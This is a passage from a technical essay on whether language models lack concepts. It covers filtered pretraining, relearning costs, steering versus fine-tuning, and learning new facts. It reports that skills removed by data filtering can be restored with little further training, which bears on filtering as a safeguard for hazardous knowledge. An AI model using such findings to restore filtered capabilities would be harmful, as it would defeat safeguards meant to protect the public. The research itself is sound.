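Suppose that in some position the fully trained model gives a legal reply a probability of 95 per cent, or odds of 19, and the model without practice gives it 50 per cent, or odds of 1. Then τ/(1 + τ) is 1/19, so τ is 1/18, or about 0.056. If we keep a tenth of the replies, the odds shrink by a factor of

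(0.1 + 0.056)/(1 + 0.056) ≈ 0.147.

That leaves odds of 19 × 0.147 ≈ 2.8, a probability of 74 per cent. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Replies kept | Odds of a legal reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 95% |
| 30% | 6.4 | 86% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 74% |
| 1% | 1.2 | 54% |
| None | 1 | 50% |

The formula applies to one position at a time. When Marosi and Antal pooled thousands of positions into one score, the score's log odds moved only about 0.6 times as far, because the model's probabilities in many positions are already close to 0 or 1 and a shift hardly changes them.

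For king safety, the formula predicted the thinned models very well using only a fully trained model and one without practice. Its typical error was 0.04 in log odds for the smallest models tested, compared with shifts of about 0.2 to 1.3. It also worked reasonably well for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter language model. For six skills in other domains, including matching brackets and writing molecules as strings of characters, its error was 0.26 to 1.7 unless the researchers fitted its parameters to the data. I would trust it as an account of check, but only as a rough guide elsewhere.

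Some of the corpus support for answering check comes from related rules. Even when the king is not in check, a player may not move it onto an attacked square or move away a piece that shields the king. Masking the loss in positions where a player could break these rules reduced corpus support by 63 per cent, compared with 19 and 33 per cent when the loss was masked in two random sets of positions.

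Corpus support fell from about 0.15 to 0.014 as the chess models improved. Models without practice at answering check also got better at it, but fully trained models improved faster. This may explain why filtering medicine had a larger effect on larger models. Larger models get further in training, including the unfiltered model against which the filter's effect is measured.

### What it costs to learn the skill later

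Marosi and Antal then put the replies back into the training loss and counted the tokens a model needed before it gave legal moves a 60 per cent probability when in check. Starting from the most advanced version of each model, this took 0.10 to 0.78 per cent of the tokens that a model of the same size needed from scratch. One model with 64 million parameters needed 270,000 tokens (about two training steps) instead of 110 million.

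These figures leave out 50 warm-up steps that restored the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The steps included no practice at replying to check, but counting them raises the figures to between 3.1 and 7.5 per cent. The target is also well below mastery. The 64-million-parameter model already gave legal moves a probability of 44 per cent, and fully trained models give them about 90 per cent.

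The percentage of data needed to close the gap fell steeply as the models improved generally. For a model with 9.7 million parameters, it was 24 per cent after 77 million tokens of other training, 11 per cent after 145 million and 0.8 per cent after 619 million. So as models improve, a filter can leave a wider gap that takes less data to close. Rathi and Radford found the same combination in medicine, where larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up.

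To test whether a well-trained network simply learns any new task quickly, Marosi and Antal invented a false rule by scrambling the names of the moves in every reply to check, always in the same way. Models trained from scratch needed almost the same amount of data for both rules, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the true one.

The scrambled-rule control also shows how much of the reduction in tokens came from general experience. In the most advanced 9.7-million-parameter model, the scrambled rule took about 13 times as many tokens as the true one, but a tenth as many as training from scratch. General experience therefore seems to have cut the tokens needed about tenfold, and what the model had already learned about check cut them about another thirteenfold.

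### How small the missing piece can be

The change in the weights was small too. Marosi and Antal froze most of the network and trained only one of its upper layers, or low-rank adapters like those in LoRA. The models still learned to respond to check, though this took 1.3 to 7.4 times as much data as training every weight.

The researchers also saved the weight change from one such run and added it to later versions of the same model without any further training. In the 64-million-parameter models, a change 1.5 per cent as large as the weights raised the probability of legal moves to between 58 and 65 per cent in every later version. It had no effect in a model that had started from different random weights. The change seems to work only by completing something that this particular network had already built from other data.

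However, the update improved only the kind of reply included in its examples. Marosi and Antal took a model whose training had included no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. Its probability of a legal move rose from 57 to 90 per cent when a knight gave check. When blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39 to 35 per cent, the same drop as after an equal amount of training on ordinary moves. The model apparently had to learn at least two concepts to cover what a chess player thinks of as "answering check". The test of blocking used only 92 positions and one training run for each kind of example.

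### Never learned, or learned and removed

The chess experiments also compared models that had never practised answering check with models that had learned to do it and then lost the skill through later training. Starting from the same score, the models that had never practised needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target. Some of the models that had lost the skill recovered most of it within 12 steps of ordinary training that included no practice at answering check, while those that had never learned it barely improved.

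Two models can fail a test equally badly even if one needs much less further training to pass it. In an extreme example, Marosi and Antal trained a model on molecular strings but withheld the learning signal for the digit that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after they restored the signal, the probability was 0.36.

Researchers compared pairs of models that both scored near zero on a skill and tried to predict which would need less data to learn it. Predictions based on the models' own scores were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions were right 85 per cent of the time when they were based instead on how well a normally trained model of the same size, at the same level of general progress, performs the skill. For anyone trying to control a frozen model, a near-zero score is therefore weak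 evidence that a concept is absent.

### Capitals, code and pictures

Starting from its last saved version, the 7-billion-parameter model that had never been trained to name capitals learned them with 1.1 to 1.8 per cent of the data needed from scratch. When Marosi and Antal scrambled which capital belonged to which country, it needed about 12 times as much. But the filter had masked capitals only where they followed the name of their country, so the model still had plenty of training in naming the country after the city, such as France after Paris. The result is therefore weak evidence about isolated facts that appear nowhere else.

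Another 7-billion-parameter model saw only 3 per cent of the usual amount of text about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. After the full data was restored, it closed half of that gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. If we include the Rust text that had slipped through the filter, it needed 28 per cent as many Rust tokens as the unfiltered model.

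The model regained vocabulary much faster than the ability to write working code. It closed half of the vocabulary gap after 9.4 million tokens of ordinary mixed text, but the share of its programs that compiled was still about 20 per cent after 126 million, close to where it had started. After 500 million tokens, that share reached 37 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the twin. Marosi and Antal write that the model regained the language in the same way as the other skills, but this describes its vocabulary better than its programs.

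These results seem to conflict with how well the filtered biology models resisted retraining. Marosi and Antal point out that the retraining amounted to only 0.055 per cent of those models' original training, while their own Rust model received up to 13 per cent. I doubt that this fully explains the difference, because the 9.4 million tokens that closed half of the gap in Rust terms contained only about 21,000 tokens of Rust. The kind of knowledge probably matters more. Rust shares much of its structure with other programming languages, and how to answer check follows partly from other rules of chess, but a specific finding about a virus can't be worked out from the rest of biology.

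Withholding examples rarely leaves a concept completely absent if other data teach part of it, and a small weight update may be enough to teach the rest. But the model can still be unable to use the part it has learned. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) connected a vision model that could recognise objects such as pizzas and umbrellas to a language model that had learned the words for them. They left those objects out of the paired images and text used to train the connection. The combined model then named the objects in 1.2 per cent of pictures, compared with 84 per cent when the training pairs included them. In a larger version with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 21.5 and 87.3 per cent.

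Each half of the system represented the concept, but the other pairs did little to link the picture to the word. The larger model described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. Gideoni and colleagues counted only answers that contained the object's name, so they scored this as a failure, even though the model had clearly recognised the food and described it in words it had been trained to use.

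## When do the weights have to change?

A small change to the weights completed the chess models' partly learned skill, but a trained vector might have done the same. A weight change can correct different inputs in different ways, which a fixed vector can't do directly. So the weights have to change only if a concept needs such corrections and the frozen network can't produce them itself.

### One push for every input

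Suppose a layer multiplies an activation x by a matrix W. Steering the layer's output gives

Wx + v,

while fine-tuning the matrix gives

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

Steering adds the same vector v for every input, while a weight change adds ΔWx, which depends on the input x. *Why Steering Works* (2026) therefore treats steering as a change to a layer's bias, the constant that many layers add after multiplying the input by their weights.

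A hypothetical model sends customers' messages to one of two desks. A refund request gives the activation (1, 0), and a repair request gives (0, 1). The output layer subtracts the second number from the first to get a score, then sends the message to desk A if the score is positive and to desk B if it is negative. Refund requests score 1 and go to A, while repair requests score −1 and go to B.

Now the company swaps the desks. A vector added just before the output layer changes both scores by the same amount, c. Sending refunds to B requires 1 + c < 0, so c < −1, but sending repairs to A requires −1 + c > 0, so c > 1. No vector can do both, however many examples it comes from and however strongly we apply it. Changing the output weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) works because ΔW = (−2, 2) subtracts 2 from the refund score and adds 2 to the repair score.

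Even here, the original weights could stay frozen if a small added network, called an adapter, calculated the push from each activation. LoRA is nearly the same, since it freezes W during training and adds ΔWx to Wx. The more basic choice is between a constant push and one that depends on the input. Steering with a probe can produce either. *WAQS* (2026) points out that the gradient of a linear probe is the same everywhere, so steering along it is a constant push. The gradient of a nonlinear probe varies, but steering along it requires recomputing it for every token.

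### What later layers can do with a constant

The argument about the desks breaks down if nonlinear layers follow the vector. Let d be the first number minus the second, and suppose the stream also holds a number k, which is normally 0. The rest of the network computes

score = d − 2 × ReLU(d + 2k − 1) + 2 × ReLU(2k − 1),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The scores are then:

| Message | d | Score when k = 0 | Score when k = 1 |
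|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Repair | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A steering vector that adds 1 to k swaps the desks. The vector contains no information about refunds or repairs, and it works only because the frozen layers already contain the reversed rule and a switch for it. In the image models, adding the same vector changed each picture differently for a similar reason.

A large enough network may contain such switches by chance. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with one hidden layer and random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function if we train only its biases. The proof starts from a small network that computes the function. A wide enough random network almost certainly contains a close copy of this small network, and the biases can switch off everything else.

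They also trained separate biases for seven image-recognition tasks in one random network with 32,000 hidden units. It did about as well as fully trained networks on most of them. But each hidden unit had its own bias, whereas a steering vector has only as many numbers as the residual stream has dimensions. The proof also requires enormous widths, so we can learn little from it about whether a particular language model has the switch we need.

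### What steering and fine-tuning can each express

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare steering and fine-tuning inside a transformer layer. Most of what they call steering uses adapters that depend on the input. In a simplified layer, the residual stream carries the activation x past a feedforward network F, and the layer returns x + F(x). Fine-tuning the network's last matrix can rescale F(x) but leaves x alone. An adapter placed after the layer receives only the sum, so it rescales both together:

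- fine-tuning: x + αF(x)
- adapter: β(x + F(x))
- both: γ₁x + γ₂F(x)

Suppose x is a single number, F is ReLU, and the task is to return the absolute value of x. At x = −1, ReLU gives zero, so fine-tuning returns −1 whatever α is. The adapter returns 2β at x = 1 and −β at x = −1, and no β makes both equal 1. Fine-tuning and the adapter together can produce −x + 2 × ReLU(x), which equals |x| for every x. Adding a constant vector also fails, because it would have to lower the result at x = 1 and raise it at x = −1.

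These limits are less strict in a real model, because fine-tuning can also change the earlier weights inside F, and because x and F(x) may point in different directions that an adapter can treat separately.

When Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and an adapter together, the two tended to learn the same update, so they constrained them to write in perpendicular directions. Across three models and three datasets, the combination beat each method alone in six of the nine cases. But a single LoRA with slightly more trainable parameters was just as good overall. The combination beat this larger LoRA in five cases, tied in one and lost in three, once by five points. The two methods can express different functions in theory, but combining them has brought only a small practical benefit so far.

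They also tested constant vectors at each layer, which is closer to ordinary steering. Over six datasets, the vectors averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model, while the adapters came within 0.9 points. In Qwen3-4B, more than half of the vectors' shortfall came from ListOps, which asks for the result of nested operations on lists of numbers. Full fine-tuning scored 77.1 per cent there, the adapter 74.0 and the vectors 65.3. An adapter restricted to a single direction scored only 63.6, so making the change depend on the input wasn't enough by itself.

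### How much of a weight change is constant?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how much of LoRA's effect a constant could reproduce. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 language models and split each update in two:

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The first term is the same for every input, like a steering vector. In the desk example, if half the messages are refunds, μ is (0.5, 0.5). The first term is then −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the whole correction depends on the input.

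Most real tasks were very different from the desk example. The constant part alone kept 85 per cent of LoRA's gain on 17 tasks testing knowledge and reasoning, and 86 per cent on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or repeating the last word of the input. Removing the constant part still left 61 to 84 per cent of the gain on the 17 tasks, depending on the removal method. The constant part is therefore usually enough to produce most of the gain, but often isn't necessary for it.

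They also found that LoRA moved the activations for different inputs in nearly the same direction. The average cosine was 0.91, not much higher than the 0.84 for a LoRA with random weights. Presumably, activations have so much in common that almost any matrix moves them in similar ways.

Gröger and colleagues then trained one vector per layer directly. The vectors averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy on the 17 tasks, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the original models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA had 9.2 million.

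They conclude that the original model already has the expertise and the vectors only put it to use. However, two of the behaviours they tested, a letter cipher and a lookup table, followed arbitrary rules that the model could not have learned beforehand, and training the vectors worked as well as LoRA on both. If a cipher pairs each of 26 letters with a different one, its key takes only about 88 bits to specify, which easily fits in 40,000 numbers. The model could already apply a key, and the vectors supplied it. A trained vector can therefore succeed by storing new information, and testing it on new words won't reveal this if they use the same letters.

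The best evidence that a weight change was needed comes from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai, while the vectors worked for only 7 or 8. The constant part of the LoRA produced none of them. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors worked for 38 to 41, so pretraining had evidently built what a constant vector needs to work.

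But LoRA could not make up for every kind of missing training. On science questions and other harder tasks, neither method did better than always giving the most common answer until training reached 105 billion tokens.

### What AxBench ranks

Comparisons between steering and fine-tuning depend heavily on how someone obtains the vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many methods on 500 concepts for each model and layer they tested, with 144 training examples per concept. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine judged ratings of concept, relevance and fluency, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison. These are averages over two layers in each model:

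| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting clearly beat fine-tuning only in the larger model. The paper also counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, although LoReFT freezes the weights and learns an input-dependent change to the activations. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction to both detect and steer a concept, then adds it as a constant vector. Its results were much closer to LoRA's than to those of difference of means, so a large part of the gap between ordinary steering and fine-tuning comes from the choice of direction.

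AxBench provides little evidence about missing concepts, because Wu and colleagues took its concepts from labels of sparse autoencoder features for the same Gemma models. Unless the automatic labels were wrong, each concept matched something an autoencoder had already found in the activations. The labels also described particular words more often than abstract ideas. AxBench therefore ranks methods mostly on concepts that the models already represent, and a method's low score doesn't show that a concept is absent. Linear probes, for example, detected the concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than nearly all of them.

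Later work changed the lower half of the ranking. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* nearly tripled the autoencoder score in Gemma-2-9B by choosing features according to their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoder features can beat simple baselines. However, it chose the best of 20 steering strengths for each feature, while the prompts had no setting to tune, so the comparison may have favoured steering.

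The biggest improvement came from training the vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, Gröger and colleagues scored 0.87 on AxBench with one trained vector per layer, compared with 0.21 for difference of means. On their own nine behaviours, trained vectors scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.17 for the best of three standard methods for extracting a vector. The direction didn't have to be exact, since a trained vector turned by up to 34 degrees (a cosine of 0.83) kept at least 90 per cent of its gain, and one turned by 50 degrees still kept half.

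### Teaching a model new facts

Teaching a model something it can't already know is a better test of whether the weights have to change. In *Novel-WD*, Méloux and Cerisara (2024) collected 338 facts newly added to the database Wikidata, such as whom a computer scientist had married, and taught them to BLOOMZ-7.1B by prefix-tuning, which leaves the weights frozen. Each fact appeared in one training sentence, and the model was tested on completing five rewordings of it.

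A one-token prefix in the first layer, trained on a single fact, raised the share of rewordings that the model completed correctly from about 5 per cent to 27 per cent. For about half of the facts, the prefix produced no improvement on the rewordings, although it had nearly always memorised the training sentence.

The model rarely learned any of the facts when one prefix had to hold 20, and never did when it had to hold 50. Prefixes in all 30 layers worked much better. With three facts, 52 per cent of completions were correct, falling to 40 per cent with 20 facts and 13 per cent with 100.

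A rank-8 LoRA, with 480 times as many trainable parameters as the one-layer prefix, reached 20.4 per cent at best. Méloux and Cerisara conclude that prefixes are better for learning new facts. But they trained both with the same initial learning rate of 0.03, far higher than is normal for LoRA. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), a LoRA learned 500 unknown facts perfectly.

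Cerisara later worked on a more careful test of fine-tuning. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, taught Qwen3-4B facts from maps of 14 small cities, such as which road is nearest to a given place. They replaced every name with a code so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew. QLoRA is LoRA applied to a model stored at low precision. The table shows each method at the point in training when its accuracy was closest to 95 per cent:

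| Method | Accuracy on reworded questions | Performance retained on unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |

Higher ranks helped the model learn more facts up to a point, but increasingly damaged its other abilities. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics, this trade-off nearly disappeared. Full fine-tuning and QLoRA at ranks 16 and 32 all averaged 42 to 43 per cent on mathematics and lost only about two points on unrelated tests. They attribute the difference to pretraining, which had already prepared the model for mathematics, while the map facts were entirely new. That is plausible, but they tried only two ranks on mathematics, and the two training sets differ in other ways.

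Putting a fact in the weights is also unnecessary if it fits in the prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests a model on questions that require it to act on a new fact or combine it with others. The original model got 4 per cent right without the fact in its prompt and 91 per cent with it. Unless there are too many facts to fit in the prompt, a weight update is worthwhile only if its score approaches 91 per cent.

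### Cannot or will not

A model that fails to express a concept may be unable to express it, or may be able to but not do so. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers reflecting opposite sides of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 to prefer one side, and tested them repeatedly during training.

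In one test, the model had to answer from a given side's point of view. In another, it only had to identify which answer expressed that side's view. A question counted as correct only if the model got it right for both sides.

The models soon chose the trained side by default. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposing side when told to, even on topics left out of training. Their ability to recognise the right answer declined at a similar rate. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually also failed to recognise the right answer, which Dierking and colleagues call a "can't" failure. Less often, it recognised the answer but didn't give it, a "won't" failure.

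But a model that fails the recognition test may still have the concept. Guessing would get both sides right about a quarter of the time, and Llama's final score was close to zero, so it must have been choosing the same answer whichever side the question asked about. This looks more like a habit of giving the trained answer than ignorance. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words.

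Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained Llama on recognition questions alone. Recognition and the ability to follow either side both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the model mostly kept its trained default. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the other failure, because the two kinds of prompt were worded very similarly. The weights did have to change for these prompts to work again, but the speed of the recovery suggests that the model still had most of what it needed, and that the change probably restored access to a concept it had already learned.

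### Tests for a concept that steering doesn't move

Suppose we want a model to write sarcastic replies, and a difference-of-means vector has no effect. The tests below run roughly from least to most effort, and we can stop once one gives us a method that works well enough.

**1. Recognition.** In this test, the model is given a sarcastic reply and a sincere one and asked which is sarcastic, once in each order. The replies should match in length and use of exclamation marks, since the model might otherwise rely on those. If it is usually right in both orders, it can detect sarcasm, and the difficulty is probably in producing it. A score near chance could mean that the model lacks the concept or that the question is badly worded. A score well below chance suggests a fixed habit of answering, as in Llama.

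**2. An explicit description.** We can explain sarcasm in the prompt and give a few examples. If the replies improve on new topics, the frozen model can do the task, and the prompt may be all we need. The prompt may have supplied the concept, as with "bluebird", so this doesn't show that training did. If the description fails, the model may lack some of the parts, or later training may have taught it to avoid sarcasm. A different description may also work better.

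**3. A probe with controls.** You can train a probe on a layer's activations, test it on topics it hasn't seen, and compare it with a control probe trained on shuffled labels. If the first probe clearly beats the control, that layer contains information related to sarcasm. But the model may not use that information, or the probe may have detected only that sarcastic text is unfamiliar. If the probe fails, a nonlinear probe or a probe on another layer may still succeed. In terms of Billa's three regimes, even a failed nonlinear probe doesn't prove that sarcasm is unrepresented, since the model may compute it only when something in the prompt calls for it.

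**4. Separation.** We can measure separation by calculating d' and the signal-to-noise ratio on examples that we didn't use to build the vector. If separation is good but steering has no effect, the likely causes are a direction the model doesn't use, an unsuitable layer or the wrong strength. Poor separation can mean that sarcastic and sincere replies overlap, but it can also come from averaging activations at the wrong tokens. Both measures can be zero for a concept that depends on a combination of facts, such as whether two people agree.

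**5. A sample-size curve.** This test compares vectors built from separate halves of the examples as the number of examples grows. If their cosine similarity is low but rising, more examples should help, but if it is high, more of the same kind won't. The two halves should use different instructions, since otherwise the vectors may be similar only because of quirks in a shared instruction.

**6. A fitted vector.** This test trains one vector per layer on the examples while the weights stay frozen. If the model writes good sarcastic replies on unfamiliar topics, adding a fixed vector at each layer is enough, and the original vector probably had the wrong direction or length. But the fitted vectors may have stored a few stock phrases, just as they stored the cipher's key, so the test should check for repeated wording. Failure is harder to interpret, because the training may have gone badly.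 Running the same procedure on a concept the model is known to express well helps check for this.

**7. A small fine-tune.** This test trains a LoRA on the same examples, with a learning rate chosen for LoRA. If the LoRA works on new topics and well-trained vectors don't, that is good evidence that the model needs corrections that depend on the input, as OLMo did at its early checkpoint. If the LoRA also fails, the cause may be too little data, too low a rank or a skill that needs much more training. The evaluation should include unrelated abilities, because in Zheng and colleagues' experiment the model learned the facts from a rank-64 update but lost most of its other performance.

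We can also count how many training steps the model needs. If it learns sarcasm after a few, it probably already had a latent version of the concept, as the partly trained chess models did for answering check. But a capable model learns many things quickly, and it may have learned only the format of the examples. We can check by training a second copy on an arbitrary rule of similar difficulty, such as being sarcastic only when the user's message has an even number of words. If both copies learn equally fast, the speed is little evidence that the model already had a concept of sarcasm.
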